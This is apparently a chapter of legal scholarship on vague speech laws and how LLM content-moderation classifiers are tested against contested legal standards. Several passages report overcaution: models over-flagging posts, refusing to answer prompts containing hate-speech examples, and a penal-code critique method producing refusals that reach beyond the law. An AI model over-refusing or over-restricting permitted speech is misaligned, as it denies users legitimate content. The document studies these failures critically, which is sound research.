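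Pitman first objected to the law's verbs, "promote" and "glorify". The Supreme Court had already found "promote" too wide in a 1964 case about a loyalty oath for teachers, and he thought "glorify" was worse. It was unclear whether a beer advertisement glorifies substance abuse or *Othello* glorifies suicide, and he expected companies facing heavy penalties to block such material to be safe. The law didn't define the harms either, so nobody could tell when drinking becomes substance abuse or when a diet becomes an eating disorder. An attorney general could pursue posts about marijuana and ignore posts about alcohol, or treat pro-LGBTQ content as "grooming".

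Texas proposed limiting the verbs to speech that helps bring about an unlawful act, much as the Supreme Court had done in *Hansen*. But a federal court can narrow a state law only if the text readily allows it. Pitman thought this text did not, because Texas had chosen wider words and applied them to things that are legal, such as having an eating disorder.

He accepted the loose terms "primarily" and "socially interact", which helped define the companies covered, partly because Facebook, Snapchat, X and YouTube all plainly qualified. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2025), a second challenge to the law, he repeated his ruling on the filtering requirement. He also found "promote" and "facilitate" too vague in a rule on advertisements for things that are unlawful for minors. But the challengers did not persuade him that "advertising" was vague, since several other courts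 had held that people commonly understand the word.

Texas also argued that platforms had little ground to object to terms found in their own moderation policies. Pitman replied that Facebook may know what it means by "glorify" but cannot be sure that the Texas attorney general or the state's courts will define it the same way.

No appeals court has decided whether he was right about vagueness. In July, Judge Douglas (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, holding that Section 230 overrode the filtering requirement and not deciding the constitutional questions. The panel lifted the injunction in the second case, mainly because the challengers had not shown that the law was likely to get their own speech blocked. Judge James Ho would have lifted both injunctions and asked the Texas Supreme Court what the law means.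 That court could have given the statute an authoritative narrow reading, which a federal judge cannot do.

Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling* reported that Texas asked the full court to rehear the case. On 28 October, the Fifth Circuit's order in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026) granted the request and vacated the panel's opinion, but did not set a date for argument. Pitman's injunctions should therefore stand for now, but both are preliminary, and the full court could again decide the case without ruling on vagueness.

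### Whether a consistent model would give notice

Casey and Niblett argue in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that lawmakers will eventually not have to choose between rules and standards. A legislature would state its goals, and machines would translate them into a catalogue of simple commands, or "micro-directives", for every possible situation. For example, a duty to drive at a reasonable speed could become a speed limit shown on the dashboard, calculated for the particular driver, road and weather. This would give drivers the certainty of a rule while keeping the flexibility of a standard.

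Under House Bill 18, a platform might use a model to check in advance whether a particular video "glorifies" suicide. If the model always returned the same answer to the same question, which real models may not do, would the law still be vague?

People would probably have better notice than they do now if they could show a draft to the model and get the verdict that the enforcer will later get, rather than having only the word "glorifies" to go on. The *Sunday Times* test allows for professional advice, and a reliable prediction is a kind of advice. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* makes the related argument that standards become less uncertain as computers get better at legal search and prediction.

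But the speaker would need the same model with the same instructions, and an update could change the verdicts overnight while the published rule stayed the same. The verdict would also have to bind whoever imposes the penalty. Otherwise, as in the situation Pitman described, the platform would have its own clear definition but the state would be free to ignore it.

A verdict on one draft also doesn't tell people much about the next one. A playwright who spends a year on a play about suicide needs to know roughly what the law allows before writing it. Testing hundreds of scenes might reveal the pattern in the verdicts, but having to clear speech with a machine before publishing it would start to look like a licensing system, which American courts treat with great suspicion.

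Keydar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that current models can supply anything like Casey and Niblett's catalogue. They describe language models as working through "rules by the millions", a huge number of small patterns learned in training and weighted together in ways nobody can easily read. People are supposed to receive micro-directives before they act, but these patterns stay inside the model. Facebook's hate speech policy grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 by the end of 2024, but a user who memorised all of it still wouldn't know how a model would weigh a particular post.

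Keydar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a short definition of hate speech and a familiar antisemitic claim, that Jews own nearly every major television channel and advertising medium in the United States. Gemini classified the claim as hate speech. When they added "According to NYT" at the start, Gemini changed its classification to "Not Hate Speech". When they instead attributed the claim to the political strategist Steve Bannon, Gemini again classified it as hate speech.

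They call this behaviour systematic and compare it to a judge's sensitivity to context. Three outputs are thin evidence for that, but they illustrate the problem with notice. The definition in the prompt did not mention sources, so a user could not have learned from it that crediting a newspaper would matter. Gemini's explanation wouldn't have helped either, because it described the newspaper version as a claim about ownership that expressed no hatred, which is equally true of the version with no source.

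### Who drew the line

Consistency would help less with arbitrary enforcement, though it would prevent some abuses. An official could not use a consistent model to punish one person and spare another for the same post. But the model might have learned to treat marijuana more harshly than alcohol, and it would then do so every time.

The objection in *Grayned* was also about who makes policy. Suppose a model reliably allows *Othello* and blocks a pop song about suicide. Neither the Texas legislature nor a court chose that result. It came from some mixture of the training data, the developer's later adjustments and the wording of the prompt, and applying it consistently doesn't make it the lawmakers' choice. Casey and Niblett leave the goals to lawmakers, but a goal like protecting children from harmful content leaves nearly all the difficult choices to the machine.

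Judges and models can both fill gaps that legislatures leave, but as Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out, people can usually contest or appeal an institution's reading. The narrow reading that saved the Rockford ordinance drew on public decisions by courts with authority over Illinois law. A line drawn by a model could have similar backing if an accountable body published it in a form people could understand, heard challenges, and then adopted or rejected it. That procedure might well meet the objection to models filling gaps, but it would also improve a line drawn by human moderators, whether or not a model applied it.

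A model can learn to predict where courts draw a line if they have decided many similar cases, but decisions in borderline cases are few or conflicting. After nine years of rulings on the clause in *Johnson*, judges still disagreed about even the method for applying it, so a model trained on those rulings could have given consistent answers only by taking a side. If models decided most new cases, they would have fewer human rulings to learn from and would increasingly be predicting their own earlier output.

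Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law*, examine the case for replacing general laws with commands tailored to individuals, and see it as a challenge to the rule of law. One reason to share their concern is that neighbours who receive different commands can't easily tell whether the state is treating them equally.

The American doctrine restrains governments such as Texas's, so it doesn't apply to Facebook's own rules. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's moderation decisions, can tell it to restore a post. But Keydar and colleagues report that in an early case Facebook asked the Board to consider only the outcome of enforcement and not the method, including whether the removal was automated. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring platforms to give users reasons for restricting their content and a way to contest the decision. Keydar and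 colleagues welcome these duties but think they don't yet close the gap between a published policy and the way a model enforces it.

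## What to check a model against when lawyers disagree

Calculating a model's precision and recall requires a list of right answers. Courts have never ruled on most of the posts a platform's model will process, so researchers usually recruit people to read a sample and decide which posts break the law. These recruits work from the same open-textured words as the model. If they interpret those words differently from one another, a low score might mean that the model misapplies the law, or only that its answers match a different lawyer's.

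### How a legal test set is made

Researchers collect posts, write instructions explaining the law, and give each post to two or more annotators, who label it separately. They measure how much the annotators agree, often with Cohen's kappa, and then merge the answers into a single "gold" label for each post. The model's answer counts as correct if it matches the gold label.

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) points out that a single label makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird, but makes less sense when two answers are plausible. Makers of legal datasets tend to merge the answers anyway. *I beg to differ* (Braun, 2023) examined how they handle disagreement and found that all the datasets it reviewed "remove all traces" of it. The publications describing the datasets often gave little information about how the original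 labels became the gold labels.

Some teams use an arbiter to settle disagreements, and others vote. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), a co-author with legal training settled every disagreement by choosing one of the labels the annotators had proposed. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a process that allows for deep and reasonable disagreements between experts. Those items go to a larger group, and the majority decides if that group can't agree either. Voting is a sensible way to reach a decision, but a doubtful case is still doubtful after the vote, and someone who sees only the gold label can't tell whether the case was doubtful or clear.

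### One hundred tweets under three laws

Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, kept their annotators' disagreements in the data. They asked three volunteers which of 100 English tweets, taken from a collection of hate speech against immigrants and women, were prosecutable under Greek, Italian and British law. The volunteers were a doctoral student in criminal law, a master's student in criminology, and someone with a master's degree in European law. They spent about three hours studying the laws and seven judging the tweets.

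| | Greek law | Italian law | British law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, lowest and highest pair | 0.12 to 0.25 | 0.31 to 0.59 | 0.30 to 0.61 |
| Average kappa | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| All three said prosecutable | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Two of three | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| One of three | 32 | 17 | 22 |
| None | 48 | 58 | 59 |

Under Greek law, at least one annotator thought that 52 of the tweets were prosecutable, but all three agreed on only 4 of them.

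One of the disputed tweets read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two annotators thought the words did not necessarily show a racial motive. The third considered when the tweet appeared, the political climate and the allusion to the US–Mexico border wall, and judged it prosecutable. Korre and colleagues don't think either side was necessarily wrong. They suggest that the guidelines specify whether annotators may use such background. That would help, but two people who both considered the background could still disagree about the motive. A guideline that excluded background would also move annotators away from what courts do, since context is one of the Rabat factors.

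These figures probably overstate how much prosecutors in Athens or Rome would disagree. The volunteers had different kinds of training, and Korre and colleagues describe none of them as a practising prosecutor or judge. The volunteers also had to apply three countries' laws to tweets with almost no context, which made it hard to tell whether a tweet could incite violence.

### Who labelled the German posts

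Specialists can agree much more closely. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, asked prosecutors from a German cybercrime centre to judge 156 posts under section 130 of the Criminal Code. Volunteers invented the posts, because the prosecutors would have had to investigate any real post they found punishable. Some lay people judged the posts using only the statute's text, while others followed a step-by-step guide that broke the offence into simpler questions. Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025), in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, report a kappa of 0.79 for the experts, 0.48 for lay people with the guide and 0.31 for lay people with the statute alone.

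So the guide helped, but lay people who used it still didn't match the prosecutors. The prosecutors also had an easier task than the one in the tweet study, because they shared a specialism and applied one familiar law. And the volunteers had tried to write posts that amounted to incitement, so few may have been as doubtful as the one about the hostel on Mill Road.

The full dataset has 1,000 posts. Besides the invented ones, it contains 425 abusive or insulting tweets, 250 inoffensive tweets on similar topics, and 168 posts from web searches and an anti-hate initiative. Later papers differ about who labelled the posts. Ludwig and colleagues write that each post received labels from experts and two groups of lay people, which is true of the invented posts, the only ones they used, but not of the rest. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (Von Cossel, 2026) is closer to the original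 account, in which two paid lay annotators labelled all 1,000 posts and a fully qualified lawyer labelled 101 of them as a check. A legal expert also resolved the lay annotators' disagreements before Zufall and colleagues trained a model on the data. The prosecutors' 0.79 is therefore no evidence that the labels on the real posts are reliable.

On the full dataset, the two lay annotators reached a kappa of only 0.33 on whether a post was punishable, and their agreement with the lawyer was only slightly higher, at 0.43 and 0.37. They agreed more on whether a post targeted a relevant group (0.53) and whether it incited violence (0.56). Agreement was close to chance (0.11) on whether a post incited hatred, probably the most open-textured of these questions. That figure is unstable because very few posts had the label, but the overall pattern supports Zufall and colleagues' view that people agreed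 on the facts and disagreed on the interpretation.

The full dataset also uses a different standard from the prosecutors'. Its "punishable" label follows the EU's minimum rules on hate speech, which do not cover "refugees" or "foreigners" without further specification, and the label leaves out the disturbance of public order. A post about asylum seekers could violate section 130(1) and still count as lawful in the dataset, so a model that applied German law correctly would be marked wrong.

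Von Cossel describes using the original logic to rebuild the label from the annotators' answers. But the published scores imply that about 80 of the 868 posts in the main test counted as illegal, compared with 40 in the entire original dataset. The two papers seem to have combined the answers differently, so another reading of the law can double the number of illegal posts even when the annotators' answers stay the same.

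### Eleven definitions and an "unclear" option

Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023), in *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, let annotators say they could not decide. The study used eleven definitions, taken from two offences in Canada's Criminal Code, four Canadian human rights codes and the policies of five platforms. The annotators, whom the paper calls "legal experts", were ten law students, on average two years into their degrees, working under a law professor. At least three students labelled each post as violating a definition, not violating one, or unclear, and the majority decided. Their agreement was 0.623 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and can handle more than two annotators.

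Of the first 488 posts, 22 violated at least one definition and 28 were unclear. A yes-or-no form would not have shown which posts were unclear.

Luo and colleagues used majority voting "to simulate a court decision", but the resemblance is slight. Judges hear arguments and deliberate, and their rulings bind people. The majority rule also applied only to whether a post violated anything. After that, a single student's view was enough to add a particular definition, so a post could be labelled as advocating genocide when only one student in three thought it did.

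### Four yardsticks

Researchers can check a model against court outcomes, the majority view of experts, the consensus of lay people, or the whole spread of expert opinion.

| Yardstick | Which sense of "faithful" it tests | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Court outcomes | Reaching the courts' results | Cases that never reach a court; rulings that a higher court might have changed |
| Expert majority | Reaching the result a court would probably reach; also using the right elements, if experts label each one | How close the vote was |
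| Lay consensus | None directly; it tests the ordinary understanding of the law | Mistakes that lay people share |
| Spread of expert views | Respecting authority over open cases, but only the first step, recognising that a case is open | Whether a dissenter had a good argument or made a mistake |

Court judgments have an authority that the other yardsticks lack, but they are scarce. Von Cossel cites an estimate that only about 1% of German court decisions are published. Later rulings can also overturn them. A test set made in 2009 might have listed the Augsburg posters as illegal, but the Constitutional Court overturned the convictions in 2010.

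Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, studied this problem using cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges decided most of the cases and a Grand Chamber of seventeen decided a few, so nobody knows how the Grand Chamber would have decided the rest. They trained models on labels made in nine different ways. If a Chamber votes 4–3 to find a violation, one method records a violation, another records no violation because at least one judge voted against it, and a third records 0.57, the share of judges who found a violation. A fourth leaves the case out because the judges were not unanimous. The choice of method changed the models' predictions, but 34 Grand Chamber test cases were too few to show which method is best.

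A majority vote among experts can be used for posts that no court has seen. It is probably a fair forecast of how a court would rule if the experts know the local law and courts, but it makes the law look more settled than it is. A majority of the three annotators judged 20 of the 100 tweets prosecutable under Greek law, but the vote on 16 of those 20 was two to one.

Lay labels are easier to collect in large numbers. Von Cossel acknowledges that they approximate common understanding rather than the doctrine in court rulings. A model might match these labels because it makes the same mistakes as the people who supplied them. The labels still have some bearing on fair notice, because most people who must obey the law also have no legal training.

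In the penumbra, the spread of expert views is the most informative thing to check a model against, because a model has to recognise that a case is open before it can refer it to someone entitled to decide. But the spread still needs interpreting. Korre and colleagues call a tweet "unlikely prosecutable" if one annotator in three voted to prosecute, which treats a count of three opinions as a forecast of what prosecutors would do. The dissenter may have had the better legal argument, or may have misunderstood a hashtag. One way to tell is to have annotators label the same texts twice, as *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* did. An annotator who changes their answer is probably unsure or careless, while one who repeats it is more likely to hold a different view of the law.

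### What happens when researchers drop the disputed cases

Researchers can avoid choosing between annotators by testing only on posts where the annotators agree. For the main test, von Cossel removed the 132 posts on which the two lay annotators had disagreed. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, and this approach is reasonable for testing the core of the offence, but it excludes many borderline cases.

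Excluding disputed cases from a test can hide large differences between models. In the Greek results, dropping the 48 tweets that divided the annotators leaves 52, of which 4 are prosecutable and 48 are not. A model that flags only those 4 tweets and one that also flags all 48 disputed tweets would both score 100% for precision and recall, although the second treats thirteen times as many tweets as criminal. The test would not detect whether the first model was narrowing the standard or the second was broadening it.

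Lay disagreement is also a poor guide to which cases fall in the penumbra. Two lay people can disagree about a post that any lawyer would find easy, or agree about one that would divide a court. Removing 132 posts because lay annotators disagreed about them probably discards some core cases and leaves some doubtful ones in. The lawyer's sample kept the posts that divided the lay annotators, and most models did worse on it. Von Cossel thinks its larger share of borderline cases is a likely reason, but the sample has only nine illegal posts, so a single error can change the results noticeably.

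Adding cases to a test can also dilute the doubtful ones. Luo and colleagues had too few violations, so they asked the students to rewrite other posts until the posts violated a definition, starting with those that had received a minority vote for a violation or an "unclear". After this and other additions, violations rose from 4.5% of the posts to 23%, while the unclear share stayed at about 5%.

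An average score can hide a model's poor performance on disputed cases even when the test includes them. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) tested LegalBERT, an older and much smaller language model, on 1,575 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights about whether a state had violated a particular article. The judges had split on only 112 of them. On F1, a score that combines precision and recall, the model got 69 out of 100 where the judges were unanimous and 54 where they split. Its overall score of 68 barely reflects that gap. Training the model on the judges' vote shares barely brought its confidence closer to those shares.

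Publishing every annotator's label and scoring the unanimous and disputed cases separately would be more informative. A single verdict on a disputed case can't show that a model is wrong, but its verdicts taken together can show whether it reads the law broadly or narrowly. A model that sided with the strictest annotator on nearly all of the 48 disputed Greek tweets would be reading the law broadly, even if a competent lawyer could defend each verdict.

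## How a legal standard is given to a model, and whether the model uses it

A model that sides with the strictest reader of the law may have misread the law in its prompt, or it may have answered from its training and made little use of the prompt. Better wording could correct a misreading, but it won't help much if the model makes little use of the prompt. Developers can give a model a legal standard by naming the law, pasting in its text, adding court definitions and past cases, rewriting it as a platform policy, or training the model on written principles. Each method can lose part of the standard or replace it with something else.

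### Naming the law or pasting its text

The simplest prompt names a provision and relies on what the model learned about it in training. In their study of section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, Ludwig and colleagues asked models whether a post was "criminally relevant according to § 130 StGB" and gave them no other legal material. Nobody can inspect what the model then draws on, which might be an old version of the section, a newspaper's summary, or a vague association between the number 130 and hate speech.

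Pasting in the statute settles which version the model uses, but leaves out court decisions that narrow it, as *Hansen* narrowed the American statute. It can also leave out other provisions that limit the pasted one. In some prompts, Ludwig and colleagues asked whether freedom of speech protected the post, and pasted in Article 5(1) of the German constitution, which guarantees free expression and rules out censorship. The prompt left out Article 5(2), which sets the limits on free expression, so a model that took the pasted text literally would find nearly any post protected.

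### Adding definitions and past cases

Courts supply much of the meaning of section 130, so a fuller prompt includes their definitions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, for example, requires hostility that goes beyond "mere rejection and contempt" before speech counts as stirring up hatred. Ludwig and colleagues combined such definitions with a series of questions about the group a post targets and what the post does to it. None of the questions covered the public peace element of the offence, so a post could satisfy them all without meeting the full legal standard.

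They also tried adding three positive and three negative examples for each question. A prompt has room for only a few cases, and the choice of cases can change the standard. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared several ways of choosing examples, using posts from the social network Bluesky. Most models did best with typical examples of each kind of violation. They did much worse, flagging too many posts, when the examples were the previously moderated posts most similar to the one under review. This was probably because Bluesky had acted against all of those similar posts, and the only acceptable examples were ten unrelated safe posts. A prompt that contained mostly convictions might also make a model flag too much.

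The system in *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled past cases instead of a written policy. It finds cases that resemble a new post and decides the verdict by a vote of their labels. A platform changes its policy by updating the library of cases. This is a little like precedent, except that judges also give reasons, which a later judge can use to explain why a similar-looking case should be decided differently.

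### Rewriting the law as a platform policy

Platforms mostly enforce their own policies, which may borrow from the law but usually have to apply in many countries. Majumdar and colleagues count about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,000 in Meta's. The policies consist of short descriptions of each label, the reasons for the rules, and detailed instructions for applying them.

Majumdar and colleagues gave models increasing amounts of Bluesky's policy and compared the models' verdicts with those of their own team. With only the short descriptions, the models applied the policy too broadly, flagging far more randomly chosen posts than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules partly corrected this, roughly halving the flagging and improving F1, the combined score for precision and recall, by up to 25%.

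Some over-flagging remained even in 2026 models. With the complete policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 only 0.31, so most of GPT-5.6's flags were wrong by the annotators' standard. These figures are rough because only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the policy. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, kept 95–96% of their verdicts as the amount of policy text changed. The amount of text could still have a large effect on flagging, because most posts are plainly harmless under any version of the policy.

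Rewriting the law can also remove an element. For *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) wrote policies for a small moderation model and deliberately left out criteria that required inferring a poster's intentions or checking whether a claim was true. This makes labels more consistent. But American law, the Rabat factors and section 130 all require intent, so an incitement policy written this way covers more speech than any of them. If the platform still calls the category "incitement", it has broadened the standard before the model labels any posts.

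### Classifiers that read a written policy

A platform can give its policy to a general-purpose model or to a classifier made for moderation. Many safety classifiers learn a fixed list of harms in training, which makes it hard to switch them to another policy. On the random Bluesky posts, Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 under its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's full policy in the prompt. Majumdar and colleagues compared it with Llama 4, a general-purpose model, which reached 0.44 with the same policy.

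OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to reason from whatever policy the prompt contains, so a platform can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model OpenAI developed it from and 43.2% for the more general GPT-5 Thinking.

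gpt-oss-safeguard also writes out its reasoning, which could help a moderator check a verdict. But OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name every rule that a conversation violated, from policies averaging about 20 rules. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. The figure fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions to others or imposed extra conditions, as legal rules often do, and to 12.9% when the policies were also rewritten in terms of invented concepts.

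The scoring is strict, since one missing rule makes an answer wrong. But the invented concepts are a useful test, because familiar ideas about harm aren't enough to answer correctly. The low score could mean that GPT-5.5 relied on those ideas anyway, or that the new framework was hard to follow.

### Training on written principles

Developers can also use written principles to train a model, so that it follows them without having them in the prompt. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. In the original version, as described by He et al., the developer starts with a model trained to be as helpful as possible and gives it harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer in light of one principle, picked at random from a list called the constitution, and the model revises its answer. After several rounds with different principles,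 the developer trains a new model on the revised answers, along with some ordinary helpful ones. In a second phase, a model compares pairs of answers and chooses the one in each pair that better fits a randomly chosen principle, and the developer uses these choices for further training.

The new model therefore learns from the critic's reading of each principle. He et al. point out that the method doesn't explicitly check whether a principle applies to a case, or allow for more than one reasonable reading of it. If the critic takes "harm" to include damage to someone's reputation, the new model will probably learn to do the same, and nobody could discover this by reading the constitution.

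In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) replaced the developer's principles with law. They chose articles of the French Penal Code for five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and abuse of vulnerable people. A classifier assigned a theme to each of 1,000 requests designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. The model answered, criticised its answer using the articles for that theme, and revised it once. Delage and colleagues did no training, so the method as tested so far is closer to pasting the law into a prompt than to the full version of Constitutional AI.

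With GPT-5 as the judge, the legal version reduced the share of harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash from 62.3% to 3.6%. Four rounds of the original critique-and-revision method reduced it to 14.5%. The legal version also did better with the other two models, Mistral 7B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

These results measure harmlessness and don't show that the models applied French law correctly. The prompt told the model to check whether an answer could lead to a violation "even minimally", and to remove anything that might encourage unethical behaviour, even in fiction. These instructions are stricter than the Penal Code. For confidential information, the model received Article 226-13, which punishes people who disclose secrets entrusted to them through their position, profession or a temporary assignment. Someone who asks a chatbot for a stranger's address usually has no such role.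 A model that refused and cited Article 226-13 would be applying the article beyond its terms, but the scoring would count its answer as a success.

Delage and colleagues leave open whether the model needed the full articles or only the names of the themes. They could have tested this by giving the model the fraud articles for a request about discrimination. If the answers had improved just as much, the content of the law would have contributed little to the improvement.

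### Asking about the wrong section

Ludwig and colleagues ran that kind of test on section 130(1), using four models from 2024 and the invented, expert-labelled posts from the German dataset. They averaged the results over six paraphrases of each prompt, since small changes in wording can affect a model's answers. The table gives each model's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

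| What the prompt supplied | Command R+ | Llama 3.1 | Phi-3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of Article 5(1), on free speech | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Text of Article 5(1) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Name of section 130(1) | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Text of section 130(1) | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Simplified text | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Text, with advice to check group and conduct | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
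| Separate questions on group and conduct | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Questions and court definitions | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Questions and examples | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Questions, definitions and examples | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Including more legal text in the prompt didn't reliably help. Three of the four models did best when the prompt named a provision without quoting it. Command R+ did best when asked about free speech, and its agreement almost vanished once the prompt included the text of Article 5(1), perhaps because that text omits the limits on free speech. Even the best scores, 0.41, were below the 0.48 that lay people reached with a step-by-step guide, and far below the experts' 0.79.

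All four models performed better with court definitions than with the questions alone. The models did badly when given examples without definitions, partly because they often refused to answer when the prompt contained more hate speech. These refusals are a side effect of safety training and have nothing to do with the legal question.

Difficulty also varied by element. When given definitions, Qwen 2 reached a kappa of 0.68 on whether a post called for violence. On whether a post incited hatred, neither Qwen 2 nor Command R+ exceeded 0.05 with any prompt. The lay annotators of the German dataset had also struggled most with that question.

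For the control test, Ludwig and colleagues kept the same posts and expert labels but asked Command R+ and Qwen 2 about other sections of the Criminal Code, including section 123 (trespass) and section 324 (water pollution). For the prompts that only named a section, they also used sections 400 and 1000, which don't exist. A model that used the section should answer "no" for every post, which would give a kappa of about 0.

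| Model and prompt | Kappa with wrong sections | Kappa with section 130(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+, section named | 0.40 to 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Command R+, full text | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Command R+, simplified text | 0.00 to 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2, section named | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2, full text | 0.16 to 0.34 | 0.20 or 0.29 |
| Qwen 2, simplified text | 0.15 to 0.26 | 0.17 |

When the prompt only named a section, Command R+ agreed with the experts' judgments on incitement more when asked about trespass than when asked about section 130(1). It seems to have been answering a more general question, such as whether the post sounded criminal. Its score of 0.32 for section 130(1) is therefore not evidence that it had learned or applied that section.

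Supplying the full text changed this for Command R+. Its agreement dropped nearly to zero under the wrong sections but stayed at 0.32 under the right one, so the text was influencing its verdicts. Qwen 2 did not clearly distinguish the right section from the wrong ones. Ludwig and colleagues report two kappas for it with the text of section 130(1), 0.20 in their main results and 0.29 in the control test, and both fall within its range for the wrong sections.

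Noticing that a law on water pollution doesn't cover a hateful post is also fairly easy. A harder test would use a related offence, such as section 111 on public calls to commit crimes, and posts that violate only one of the two provisions.

Ludwig and colleagues then compared each model's verdicts on free speech with its verdicts on section 130(1). They counted a contradiction when a model judged a post to be both protected and punishable, or neither. Contradictions occurred in 60% of cases for Command R+ and 27% for Qwen 2 when the prompt only named the provisions, and in 34% and 38% when it included their text.

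Some of these may not be real contradictions. A criminal insult to one person can be neither protected speech nor incitement to hatred, and "protected" is an understandable answer even for a punishable post when Article 5(1) is given without its limits. Still, 60% is a poor result, because answers chosen by coin toss would contradict each other only half the time.

*Munich_Z@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, a follow-up study by Ludwig and Altmann, tested Command R+ again, along with the newer Phi-4 and Qwen 3, using written definitions of different attacks on Germany's democratic order. With the definitions alone, the models' F1 was between 0.31 and 0.41, compared with 0.29 for random guessing. Adding examples or instructions to reason step by step raised the best score to 0.57.

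Ludwig and Altmann looked at the posts that every model got wrong under every prompt. Half of those labelled harmless contained a call for violence that wasn't clearly aimed at the state, such as "Someone should shoot him!" The models apparently responded to the violence and overlooked the definition's requirement that it target the state. In other supposed errors, the models may have followed the definition where the annotators did not. The "subversive" category required a call to remove the government by force, but the annotators applied it to a post urging friends and family to vote nationalist.

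### Swapping and changing the definitions

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used codebooks, in which social scientists define the categories they use to sort texts. They shuffled the definitions so that every label had another category's. If the label "rally" had the definition of a march, for instance, a model that followed the codebook would have to call a march a "rally".

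On news reports of American protests, Mistral 7B followed the shuffled definitions in 11% of cases and the original ones in 56%. Llama 3.3, with ten times as many parameters, followed the shuffled definitions in 24.5% of a smaller sample and the original ones in 57%.

A human assistant might also hesitate to call a march a "rally" and suspect a mistake in the codebook. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they tested swapped labels rather than new boundaries, which are the more common problem in law. But "incitement" also has an everyday meaning, so a developer who puts the text of section 130(1) under that label is relying on the text to override whatever the model already associates with the word.

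The audit also suggests that a model could keep applying an old definition after the law changes. When Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models (trained them further on labelled texts), the models became more accurate under the original codebook but also more likely to keep following it when the definitions changed. Labelled examples in the prompt had a similar effect. Mistral's F1 under the fully shuffled codebook was about 0.02 when the examples still carried the old labels, and between 0.49 and 0.70 when Mishra and colleagues relabelled them to match. So if a court narrows an offence and a platform updates the definition but not the examples, the model could keep applying the old scope.

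Other studies find that definitions matter more. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reports that swapping or corrupting the definitions significantly reduced performance, and takes this as evidence that models rely on them heavily. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the audit. The drop shows that the definitions affected the answers, but the models may have been confused by the changed definitions rather than following them. Counting the answers that match the new definition, as Mishra and colleagues did, is a stricter test.

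Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, built definitions of hate speech piece by piece from components of 20 existing ones and tested them on three small or medium-sized models. Flan-T5 did better with any definition than with none. Llama 3 did best with no definition on two of the three datasets, and the researchers suspect that one of these, HateCheck, was in its training data. More detail generally lowered Mistral's scores at first, but adding a list of protected characteristics and a sentence about coded or indirect hate raised them.

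Some changes affected the cases one would expect from their content. When Melis and colleagues added an exception for offensive remarks about a person's traits, ideas or opinions, Mistral's error rate on misleading but non-hateful posts fell from 35% to 23%, although the model's overall score did not improve.

*Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024) found similarly mixed results. A definition that covered attacks on individuals led a model to flag more of them, but the study concluded that the models relied more on their internal knowledge than on the definition in the prompt. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) found that all four models it tested were also sensitive to a feature with no legal meaning, the order in which a codebook listed its categories.

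These tests mostly used small, older models, and even the November 2026 audit used Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and versions of Llama 3. The Bluesky results show that a fuller policy changes what 2026 models flag. But a model could respond to extra detail and still rely on what it learned in training when the prompt contains the wrong law. Nobody seems to have repeated the wrong-section test on a 2026 model, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.

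### Training on policies that conflict

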